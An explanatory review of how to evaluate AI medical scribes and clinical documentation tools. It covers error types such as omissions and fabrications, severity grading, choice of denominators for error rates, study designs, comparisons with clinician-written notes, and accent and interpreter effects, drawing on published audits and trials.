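# Evaluating AI scribes and clinical documentation tools: what to measure beyond transcription accuracy

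## What AI scribes do, and how their effects reach patients

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note from it. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and the signed version becomes part of the patient's record. Vendors and researchers also call these products digital scribes, or ambient scribes because the microphone picks up ordinary talk in the room. With older dictation software, the clinician composes the note aloud and the software only types it.

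Doctors have taken up scribes quickly. In early 2024, nearly a third of medical groups reported that they had adopted one, according to Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*. The Peterson Health Technology Institute predicted in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025) that scribes would be one of the most quickly adopted technologies in the history of healthcare. Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, reports in *Less Typing, More Talking* that its active users rely on a scribe for 76% of their scheduled office visits. Regulation has lagged behind. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device.

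The same kind of language model drafts other clinical documents. A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for the patient's own doctor. A pre-operative assessment records whether a patient is fit for anaesthesia and surgery. A chart summary condenses years of records before a visit. These tools mostly start from text already in the record, so their errors don't usually come from mishearing, but a clinician still has to check the fluent draft before someone else acts on it.

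### From the conversation to the record

For *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) watched clinicians use scribes in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands. The clinician greeted the patient, asked for consent and started recording on a desktop computer or a phone close enough to catch both voices. The clinician then mostly stopped typing and talked.

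An AI scribe receives only sound, so it can't record a lump that the doctor feels but doesn't mention, or a painful spot that the patient points to without naming. Clinicians in the Midlands study changed how they spoke so that the recording would contain their reasoning.

Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains that several word sequences may fit the same stretch of sound, and the software picks a likely one from the signal and from patterns in earlier data. Noise, overlapping voices, unfamiliar accents and specialist vocabulary all make the choice harder. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products and found that side conversations and extra people in the room lowered the quality of transcripts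 and notes.

The software must also work out who spoke, a step called speaker diarization. It groups stretches of speech by voice and then labels each voice as clinician, patient or relative. An error here can change the meaning even when every word is transcribed correctly. For example, the note may record a doctor's question about blood in the stool as the patient's complaint, or a father's heart attack as part of the patient's own history.

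A large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, then drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about format. Many products use the SOAP layout, which covers what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan. Ha and colleagues found that nearly all the products they tested took about a minute to draft a note from a 15-minute visit. The note is much shorter than the conversation, so the model leaves out most of what people said. It can also add statements that nothing in the conversation supports.

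The clinician checks the draft, edits it and signs it. If the scribe runs separately from the record system, the clinician also copies the text into that system by hand. The next doctor relies on the signed note for the patient's history, coders turn it into billing codes, and the patient may read it. In the medical informatics editorial *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) call scribes a "gateway technology" because other software, including other AI tools, will also act on what the note contains.

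### Why a good transcript does not make a safe note

Word error rate is the standard measure of speech recognition accuracy. To calculate it, an evaluator compares the software's transcript with a careful human one and counts the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and added words (I). The rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words spoken, and every word has equal weight.

Suppose a doctor asks about chest symptoms and the patient gives this 20-word answer: "No chest pain. I get a bit short of breath on the stairs, um, you know, since about last Tuesday." One speech recogniser drops only the first word. Its error rate is 1/20, or 5%, but the transcript describes a patient with chest pain who gets breathless on exertion, which is a reason to look urgently for heart disease. Another recogniser drops "um", "you", "know", "about" and "the". Its error rate is 5/20, or 25%, but no clinician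 would treat the patient differently because of it. Over a whole visit of 2,000 words, the lost "no" adds 0.05 percentage points to the error rate.

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tested how closely word error rate follows clinical risk in *WER is Unaware*. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with transcripts produced by commercial speech software. For each pair, they judged whether someone reading only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently and, if so, whether the difference had minimal or significant clinical impact. Word error rate tracked these ratings only loosely. Measures that compare meaning instead of spelling did somewhat better, but none was reliable.

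The sample was unusual, which limits how far the statistics generalize. The researchers left out perfect transcriptions and added bad ones, so the average error rate was about one word in two, in utterances of about 11 words. The two clinicians also gave the same rating only 79% of the time. The point about the lost "no" doesn't depend on these statistics, because it follows from the formula.

A better count of transcript errors would not solve the problem, because errors also disappear and arise after transcription. Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes, four of which gave a full transcript, on recordings of 14 acted visits. They counted only transcript errors that could change the note, and on average 19.5% of these reached it. The product with the fewest transcript errors (6.3 per visit) misstated or omitted 23.2% of the key clinical facts in its notes, and the product with the most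 (22.1 per visit) misstated or omitted 23.3%. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model partly makes up for misheard words by using context. However, 14 visits are too few to rank products with confidence, and another product with a clean transcript had the lowest share of note errors (16.7%).

A scribe can transcribe every word correctly and still write the wrong plan. Suppose the doctor tells the breathless patient, "Let's book a treadmill test. Actually, with your knee, no, we'll do a heart scan instead," and the draft plan reads "treadmill test". *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a similar error in a test consultation from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues. The clinician suggested a thumb spica, a rigid splint for the base of the thumb, and then chose a wrist brace, but one scribe's note listed the spica as applied. This was one product in one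 staged visit, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

Word error rate still has a narrower use, because it can show whether speech recognition works worse for some patients than for others. Kuhn cites a study of home-health visits in which transcription was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) proposes auditing error rates by language, accent and dialect first, then speaker labelling, then what the note leaves out. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also assesses transcription and speaker labelling separately. Errors in drug names are worth counting separately too, since many of the medication errors that Anderson and colleagues found in notes seemed to start as misheard words.

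### The chain from draft to patient

A scribe's effects pass from the draft note to the signed note, then to the clinician's work, the clinician's decisions and the patient. Evaluators can measure the effects at each stage, but a good result at one stage does not establish a good result at the next.

| Link | What an evaluator can observe | How it can go wrong although the link before it went well |
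|---|---|---|
| Draft note | Errors and gaps, against the recording | The transcript is perfect and the draft contains a plan that the doctor withdrew |
| Signed note | What the clinician changed, and which errors remain | The draft is so good overall that the clinician skims it and misses its one serious error |
| Clinician's work | Time on notes, evening work, exhaustion | The signed note is accurate, but fixing the draft took longer than writing from scratch |
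| Decision | Diagnoses, orders, prescriptions, referrals, billing codes | The clinician finishes early, having never stopped to think the case through on paper |
| Patient | Symptoms, complications, missed diagnoses, experience of care | The prescription is right, but the patient's letter gives the old dose |

Failure at one step does not always lead to failure at the next, either. A careful clinician can turn a poor draft into a sound note, which is why clinicians are required to review drafts.

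AI scribes can also affect patients in ways that don't involve the note. Ekstrom distinguishes the effects of the draft note from those of having a recording device in the room. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues in which a meaningful proportion of patients said they might hold back sensitive information with an always-listening device present. If a patient doesn't mention their drinking for this reason, their care can be worse even though an audit of the note against the recording would find no errors.

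### Study designs and what each can show

Researchers use four main designs to find out whether a scribe caused a change.

The simplest design is the before-and-after study. Say a hospital's doctors spend 60 minutes a day on notes in January, get a scribe in March and spend 48 minutes in May. The scribe may explain the 12-minute drop, but a quieter season or a new template in the record system may also explain it. If the doctors volunteered in an especially bad month, some improvement was likely even without the scribe. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), a hospital study across several sites, has this design.

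A difference-in-differences analysis adds people who did not adopt the tool. If their time fell from 58 to 53 minutes over the same months, the estimated effect of the scribe is the adopters' 12-minute drop minus 5, or 7 minutes. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scribe, and early adopters may well differ from their colleagues in ways that make the assumption false. Kuhn lists a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues that compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five academic medical centres. The clinicians chose for themselves whether to adopt.

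A randomised trial removes that choice by assigning scribes by chance, so the groups should differ only by luck in everything else. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two products or to their usual way of working for two months. Physicians given a scribe used it in only 33.5% of visits with one product and 29.5% with the other. The trial therefore estimates the effect of offering doctors a scribe, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one in every visit. It also had no realistic chance of detecting rare harm. It included about 15,000 visits with a scribe, so if the tool seriously hurt one patient in 10,000, the expected number of cases would be one or two.

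In a stepped-wedge trial, every group eventually gets the tool, in random order. Twelve clinics might start in groups of three, one group each quarter. In most quarters some clinics have the scribe while others wait, so clinics can be compared with each other and with their own earlier results. The design suits a health system that has already decided to buy a scribe. Once the last group starts, however, no comparison group remains, so the trial may miss a harm that takes a year to surface, such as a delayed cancer diagnosis. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro note that vendors may change or retrain the model a scribe uses, in which case the first and last clinics may not have tested quite the same product.

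### What researchers have measured so far

Most of the evidence comes from weaker study designs and concerns the middle of the chain. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a scoping review, a survey that maps existing research without pooling results, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Of the 52 studies it covers from 2023 to 2026, four were randomised trials and most of the rest were small pilots or observational studies. Clinicians were consistently satisfied. Few studies formally audited the notes for accuracy, and those that did found substantial error rates and recurring omissions. Almost none reported patients' views, differences between patient groups or harm, and few recorded room noise or microphone position. The review also offers a checklist for evaluations, REDI-ADS.

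Other reviews, with different search criteria, also found little. According to Medical Economics (2026), University of Edinburgh researchers screened 1,333 search results for work on how health services implement scribes and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical. *Validating Digital Scribes* (Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 evaluations, none of which used an established, published validation framework.

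Ekstrom looked more closely at six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in routine use and sorted what each had measured into six domains. A domain counted as systematically measured if the researchers used a validated questionnaire, data from the record system or a structured audit. Clinicians' impressions counted as subjective.

| Domain | Measured systematically | Subjective impressions only | Not reported |
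|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinician satisfaction | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Communication with patients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| How well the note preserves the patient's story | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Differences between patient groups | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Even the count in the first row is probably too high. Ekstrom's stated threshold for efficiency is documentation time from the record system's logs, but for two of the five studies the only clinician data listed are surveys. None of the six studies had a group of clinicians working without a scribe over the same period, and follow-up ran from one month to about a year. However, Ekstrom picked the six studies as illustrations and sorted them alone, and the sample omits both the trial by Lukac and colleagues and the five-centre comparison by Rotenstein and colleagues. The zeros in the bottom rows are good evidence that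 studies in this field tend not to address these questions, but they do not prove that nobody has.

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro ask whether the field is measuring what matters. They accept that scribes probably save time in the settings where researchers have tested them, mainly primary care and outpatient clinics, but they want to know whether patients do better or worse than with other ways of writing notes. A fair answer has to count the harm with and without a scribe, because tired and overloaded clinicians make mistakes too, and a scribe may prevent some of those while adding new ones.

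Their more distinctive worry is that software writing the note may take away some of the thinking a doctor does while writing it, such as sorting the facts, deciding what matters and testing explanations. They cite one early signal, from a South Korean tool that drafts pre-anaesthetic assessments. Experts rated most of its drafts positively but judged that about one in six would have a negative effect on clinical decisions. The tool is not a scribe, and the experts rated drafts rather than following patients, so the figure is weak evidence of how often scribes mislead doctors.

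According to the editorial, one reason better evidence has been slow to come is that many scribes fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. No regulator therefore requires safety data, and vendors gain little by publishing any. Hospitals have not supplied the missing evidence either. Of Ekstrom's six evaluations, five collected no data on individual patients, and the sixth had only interviews with some patients.

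## Counting and grading errors in notes

To audit draft notes, researchers have to decide what counts as an error, how serious each error is, and what to divide the total by. Teams have made these choices differently. Published error rates range from about 1.5% to 70%, and much of that gap comes from how the rates are calculated.

### Five kinds of error

Audits of scribes mostly sort errors into some version of five classes. An omission is a relevant fact that was mentioned in the visit but is missing from the note. Anderson and colleagues played acted visits to five scribes. In one visit, a pregnant patient mentioned an aspirin allergy, and two of the five notes left it out.

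A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the visit supports. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven products on eight acted consultations, gives the example of a note that includes "no chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain during the visit.

A wrong detail is a false statement about something real, such as a note that says a symptom has lasted a week when it has lasted a year. A wrong duration is much easier to miss than a wrong detail absurd enough for anyone to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a scribe working in Dutch that turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun".

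A wrong-speaker error credits a statement or a condition to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes errors collected from real clinics, including a note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own. Misplaced content is information in a part of the note where it misleads. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports notes of telephone consultations that recorded the patient's own account as physical examination findings, so a later doctor would assume that someone had examined the patient.

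Studies define these classes differently. If a patient has swollen knees and the note says "no swelling", Draper and colleagues would classify this as a factual inaccuracy, separate from hallucinations. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, would classify it as a hallucination of the "negation" type. Of the 191 hallucinations they found, only 82 were inventions in the narrow sense, while 56 were negations, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 supplied a cause that nobody had stated.

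The number of omissions counted in a note depends on who decides what is relevant. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether the draft lacked anything they would have included themselves. Anderson and colleagues used a list of key facts that two clinical experts wrote for each case. Under the first method, a physician who writes brief notes would report few omissions, regardless of what the software left out.

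### Grading possible harm

The simplest severity scale has two levels. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. They graded the major errors with a method from medical device safety that combines how bad the consequence would be with how often the error occurs. The frequency bands are wide, with "medium" covering 10% to 60%.

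Anderson and colleagues adapted a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. It runs up to 4 for a potentially fatal error, and they treated scores of 2 or more as moderate-to-severe. Two clinicians rated each error and agreed 98.1% of the time, counting ratings one point apart as agreement. This is a lenient measure, because one point can separate low harm from moderate harm.

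Taylor and colleagues had each physician grade errors in their own notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). A note that wrongly said the patient was on methadone got a 3, and one that wrongly said the patient had diabetes got a 4. They counted the 23 of 142 errors graded 4 or 5 as serious. Including grade 3 would have raised the count to 59. The published table puts grade 0 under "no concerns", although the examples of grade 0 include advice on substance abuse that the clinician never gave. The fabrication count therefore seems to leave out fabrications that physicians considered harmless.

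Some evaluators combine severity grades into a single score. Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate each error from 1 to 5 and used the average as the error's weight, w. They then calculated a linear total, which adds up w for every error, and an exponential total, which adds up e^w − e. The exponential score of an error is 0 for a weight of 1, about 4.7 for 2, and about 52 for 4.

The choice between a linear and an exponential score can reverse a ranking. If one product makes four errors of weight 2 and another makes one error of weight 4, the first is worse on the linear score (8 against 4) and the second is worse on the exponential score (52 against 19). Draper and colleagues argue that harm rises steeply with severity, which is plausible, but no patient data establish how steeply. A buyer learns more from the number of errors at each severity level than from either total.

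### Four rates from one audit

In a hypothetical audit of ten visits, the patients and doctors mentioned 400 relevant facts, and the scribe wrote ten notes totaling 250 sentences. Reviewers found 24 errors: 16 omissions, 3 fabrications, 4 wrong details and 1 wrong-speaker error. They judged five of these errors clinically significant, and those five were spread across four notes.

| Rate | Formula | Result |
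|---|---|---|
| Errors per note | errors ÷ notes | 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | notes with at least one ÷ notes | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Omission rate | omissions ÷ relevant facts spoken | 16 ÷ 400 = 4% |
| Fabrication rate | fabrications ÷ sentences written | 3 ÷ 250 = 1.2% |

A vendor advertising that 98.8% of the scribe's sentences contain no fabrication and a newspaper reporting that four in ten of the same scribe's notes contain an error that might change a patient's care could both be right.

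Each rate also changes for reasons unrelated to safety. If the scribe wrote notes twice as long with the same three fabrications, the fabrication rate would halve to 0.6%, but patients' records would contain the same false statements. If all five significant errors were in one note, the share of affected notes would drop from 40% to 10%. Errors per note counts a missing hobby the same as a missing allergy.

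The omission rate depends heavily on its denominator. Suppose the ten transcripts contain 1,100 sentences, including greetings and repetition, and each omission corresponds to one sentence. An auditor who divides by sentences instead of relevant facts gets 16 ÷ 1,100, or 1.5%.

Asgari and colleagues used this denominator. They reported that 1.47% of note sentences contained hallucinations (191 of 12,999) and that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences (1,712 of 49,590). They correctly conclude that omissions are more common, but because the two percentages have different denominators, they make the ratio look like a little over two to one, when by count it is nine to one. The results look much less reassuring per note. The 450 notes averaged 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations each, including 0.8 major errors.

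### What the audits found

Five audits show that error counts depend heavily on the material and the reviewers. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, which a physician edited into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's lines while a commercial scribe was running. Using two products and two residents per script produced 44 draft notes. The residents then marked the errors, and two researchers sorted them into classes.

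Biro and colleagues found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes, an average of 2.9 per note. The two products had similar averages, 3.0 and 2.8, but a different mix of errors. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's, while a quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text. A buyer who compared only errors per note would have missed this difference. Biro and colleagues did not grade the errors by severity.

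Anderson and colleagues counted and graded the errors in notes from their 14 acted visits. On average, the notes misstated or omitted 26.3% of the key facts, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. An average of about three errors per note could have caused moderate-to-severe harm. That average includes a free product with 6.2 such errors per note, while the four commercial products ranged from 1.4 to 3.0.

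The free product made the only error that the raters thought could kill someone. A doctor told a patient with pneumonia and sepsis that they needed immediate admission and named an intravenous antibiotic and its dose. In the note, admission was something to consider and antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection.

The products also made errors on different facts. Only 35.8% of the key facts were right in all five notes, and 4.3% were wrong in all five. The other 60% were right in some products' notes and wrong in others. An audit of one scribe is therefore weak evidence about another.

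Asgari and colleagues, all of whom worked for the scribe company Tortus AI, ran the largest of these audits. They had GPT-4 write notes from written transcripts of mock consultations, mostly in primary care, so their figures include no errors from mishearing. Two doctors reviewed each note, first checking whether the transcript supported every sentence of the note, to find fabrications, and then whether the note included every relevant sentence of the transcript, to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

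The study's headline rates don't describe any particular product, because the 450 notes come from 18 set-ups with 25 notes each, including prompts that the team rejected and a run in which clinicians wrote the notes. One rejected set-up, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing, produced 72 major errors in 25 notes, while the best set-up produced two. The model was the same throughout, so the instructions a vendor gives a model can greatly affect the number of errors. But the team refined its prompts on the same consultations it used to score them, so the best result probably overstates how well that set-up would do on new consultations.

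Taylor and colleagues audited notes from real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and rated 356 of the drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, fabrications in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They graded an error 4 or 5 in 5.3% of the notes. They worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form. The researchers kept the form short so that busy physicians would fill it in, but the error rates are probably too low as a result.

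| Audit | Notes | How reviewers looked for errors | Omissions | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44, from scripts of real visits | Residents who had read the doctor's part | 83% and 54% of errors | Not graded |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, from acted visits | Against a prepared list of key facts | 76.3% of errors | 3.0 per note |
| Draper and colleagues | 56, from acted visits | Against a checked transcript | 83.8% of errors | 5.3% of omissions, 18.8% of fabrications |
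| Asgari and colleagues | 450, from transcripts | Sentence by sentence, in both directions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 0.8 per note |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, from real visits | The visit's own physician, from memory | 18% of notes | 5.3% of notes |

The 18% in the last row can't be compared directly with the 83% in the first, because one is a share of notes and the other a share of errors. Omissions were 45% of the errors that Taylor and colleagues counted.

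Omission is the largest class of error in all five audits, but not in every study. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026), a study of simulated handovers from the operating room to intensive care, found 18 errors in five draft notes, and wrong output was the most frequent class. Fox and colleagues, who used AI models as strict reviewers, found that only 23.1% of errors were omissions.

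On average, a false statement is more dangerous than an omission. In the audit by Draper and colleagues, 18.8% of fabrications had a severity of 4 or more, against 5.3% of omissions. Asgari and colleagues graded 44% of hallucinations as major, against 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so common that they still made up most of the serious errors (60% in the first study and 77% in the second). A safety check that looks only for invented content would therefore miss most of the risk.

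The physicians in the audit by Taylor and colleagues reported a different balance, with nine serious fabrications and seven serious omissions. These numbers are small, and the reviewers may have missed some omissions because they had no transcript.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Biro and colleagues explain the difficulty in terms of memory. A clinician can catch a false statement by recognising that something on the screen is wrong, but catching an omission means recalling a detail from the visit without a prompt. Suppose a patient mentioned in passing that her sister had ovarian cancer. The doctor may notice the error if the note has "no family history of cancer", but if the note leaves out family history, nothing in it looks wrong. The task gets harder when the doctor reviews the note after seeing several more patients.

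An auditor can avoid the problem by listing the relevant facts before reading the note, as the experts did in the study by Anderson and colleagues. Those experts found 16.4 errors per note, while the residents in the study by Biro and colleagues found 2.9. The two studies covered different visits and products, and the confidence interval reported for the 16.4 is 9.0 to 11.0, which excludes the estimate itself, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. Still, an auditor with a prepared list should find more missing facts than one relying on a general impression.

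Longer visits may need closer checking. Draper and colleagues found that each product wrote notes of similar length for every consultation, including an 11-minute visit about diarrhoea and a 5-minute visit about headaches. Notes had a median of five errors for the rash consultation, where the doctor was unsure of the diagnosis, and zero for the headache consultation, which had a clear diagnosis and plan. An evaluation that uses only simple cases will therefore overstate a scribe's accuracy.

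### What a recording cannot hold

An AI scribe receives only sound, so an auditor who checks its draft against the doctor's own note can mistake an unspoken finding, such as a limp, for an omission by the scribe. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, faced this problem in 45 rehabilitation sessions, where much of what matters is how the patient moves. They broke each therapist's note into single claims and had five judges vote on whether the transcript supported each one. This let them score the software separately on what people had said aloud.

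Suppose a therapist's note contains 20 claims, 15 of which were spoken aloud, and the draft contains 12 of those 15. The draft captured 60% of all the claims and 80% of the spoken ones. An audit should report both figures. The 80% is the fair measure of the software, which could not have heard the other five claims. The 60% still matters to the patient, because those five findings will reach the record only if the clinician adds them.

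*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also processes video, on simulated medication histories. Its record differed from a human scribe's reference in 46 of 2,160 data points, about 2%. Ten of these were omissions and 36 were false entries, including several misnamed combination drugs and a prawn allergy recorded as "no known allergies". Video may therefore reduce omissions, which are hard to spot, but leave false entries, which are more often serious on the evidence above.

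### Human notes err too

An error rate for AI scribes means little without the rate for notes that clinicians write themselves. Anderson and colleagues cite research that found errors in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes made with dictation software, so the human baseline is as uncertain as the scribes' rate. Ten of the 16 evaluations that Kerimoğlu and colleagues reviewed compared summaries written by software with those written by clinicians.

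The best-known figures come from *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author works for Suki, the vendor of the scribe tested. For each of 97 recorded visits in five specialties, the scribe wrote one note and a specialist wrote another. Two reviewers from the same field then rated both notes without knowing which was which. They marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

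The direction of this result is credible, because a vendor has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own product's errors. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, and a longer note has more chances to get a yes. The reviewers did find the AI notes more thorough and much less succinct.

Suppose that doctors and AI scribes both invent something in 1.1% of their sentences, and that a doctor's note has 20 sentences while a scribe's has 35. The chance that a note contains at least one fabrication is then 1 − (1 − 0.011)^20, or about 20%, for the doctor, and 1 − (1 − 0.011)^35, or about 32%, for the scribe. These lengths are hypothetical, but they show that length alone could produce a gap of this size. Counting fabrications per sentence would show whether it does. The patient's next doctor still has to deal with every false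 statement in the note, however long the note is.

The physicians' notes were also unusual because the specialists had not been at the visits and wrote from the recording and transcript. They could replay anything they had missed, which a doctor typing between appointments can't do, so they may have made fewer errors than usual. One physician wrote all the notes in each specialty. Both obstetrics reviewers strongly preferred the physician's notes, but that may be because of the specialty or because that physician wrote well. The team screened 930 visits and kept 126 as eligible, after removing recordings with identifying details, very poor audio or a language other than English.

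Other comparisons have mixed results. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, their notes had fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations than the software's. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of clinician and AI scribe notes from the same appointments. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5), and the scribe's scored clearly higher on thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). Fox and colleagues cite a larger comparison by Reddy and colleagues in which human note-takers scored higher than AI scribes on every quality domain.

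A fair comparison would set the scribe's notes against those that clinicians write in ordinary practice. A health system could record consenting patients' visits, randomly assign the scribe to half of them, and audit the signed notes from both halves. It would need many clinicians, so that one careful writer couldn't decide the result. Reviewers would use the same error list and the same denominators for every note. They would also need the treating clinician to write down, straight after the visit, anything seen but not said. Otherwise they would mark true findings in the clinicians' notes as fabrications, and the scribe would look better than it should.

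Blinded reviewers may still guess from length and layout which notes came from software. Evaluators could put all the notes into one template before review, although this would hide any misplaced content.

### Accent, language and interpreters

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for some patients. Ekstrom proposes a staged audit to check for such differences from the transcript through to the note, because a difference in transcript error rates does not prove a difference in note error rates.

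Most of the published evidence concerns the transcript. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) summarises a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues of five commercial speech recognisers. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. More than 20% of the audio snippets from Black speakers produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from White speakers. The recordings were interviews, not medical visits, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, so these figures are not reliable estimates for current scribes, but they are a good reason to measure the gap again.

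An interpreter makes speaker labelling harder, since a third voice repeats everything in another language. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether two scribes would carry an interpreter's mistakes into their notes, and they know of no earlier study of the question. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as patient, clinician and interpreter, with 20 deliberate interpreting errors. One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors into its notes and the other carried 12.

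The two scribes did much worse with the patient's words. One carried over 8 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient and 3 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician, while the other carried over 10 and 2. In one scene, the patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well, but the interpreter left this out, and one of the notes then included "no other hearing problems". Sometimes a scribe picked up the correct information from the original Spanish, as when one note included a child's wheeze that the interpreter had dropped. Rabotin and colleagues looked only at the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it but used the interpreter's English instead.

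Some of their cases don't fit the usual error classes. In one, the clinician told the patient to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes' notes recorded six, which matched what the clinician said but not what the patient was told. In another, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools. Excluding such denials from the carried-over errors lowers the two scribes' totals from 11 and 12 to 9 and 11. Twenty scripted errors are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how an interpreter's error can lead to an error in the note.

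There is little other evidence on whether scribes make more errors for some groups of patients. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (2026) describes 64 assessments of notes from role-plays and prerecorded conversations, but physicians rated overall quality and did not count errors. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether each note might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group, and the physicians flagged four of the 356 notes. Reviewing notes one at a time can catch a prejudiced phrase, but it can't reveal that a scribe omits, say, twice as many facts for patients with a strong accent, because each of those notes may look ordinary.

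To find a difference in error rates between groups, an auditor has to calculate each group's rate separately, and the audit has to be large. If 5% of notes have a serious error in one group and 10% in another, an audit needs about 430 notes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Routine use won't supply these notes evenly. Wolfe and Welsh found that emergency clinicians mostly used scribes in less urgent visits without an interpreter. An auditor who samples existing scribe notes will therefore see few of the visits where errors seem most likely, and would have to deliberately record extra interpreted visits.

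## How several physician reviewers can establish safety

One reviewer's error count depends on both the notes and the reviewer, and separating the two requires a second reviewer. Physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues each graded their own drafts, so the researchers can't tell how much of the serious-error rate reflects the scribe and how much reflects the strictness of individual doctors. They propose that future studies have several reviewers check each note against a transcript, using standard severity ratings.

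A panel of several clinicians can establish safety by independently rating the same notes against one written set of criteria. Small choices in how the panel works can change its result considerably.

### Running the review

The organisers should first choose the notes by drawing a set number of visits at random from each specialty, because specialties differ in difficulty. Palm and colleagues took 20 visits from each of five specialties, then dropped three obstetrics visits because the patient's voice was missing from the recording. Equal numbers give a result for every specialty, but a pooled average must then be weighted by each specialty's share of visits. If 2% of primary care notes and 10% of cardiology notes contain a clinically significant error, a sample split equally between them gives a rate of 6%. In a health system where 90% of visits are primary care and 10% are cardiology,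 the true rate is 2.8%.

Complexity needs the same treatment, since Draper and colleagues found the most errors in a consultation where the doctor was unsure of the diagnosis. Small samples also make it hard to compare groups. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, neurology notes averaged more than 41 points out of 50 and cardiology notes averaged 32. The differences among the four specialties could still be due to chance (P = 0.09) because ratings varied so much within each specialty.

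Reviewers then need the recording, or a transcript that a person has checked. In *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality*, the raters listened to the whole consultation before they read any summary, an order that helps reviewers notice omissions. Palm and colleagues gave reviewers the audio and the machine transcript that the scribe's language model had worked from. If the speech software misheard a drug name, the wrong name would appear in both the transcript and the note, and a reviewer who skipped the audio would mark it correct.

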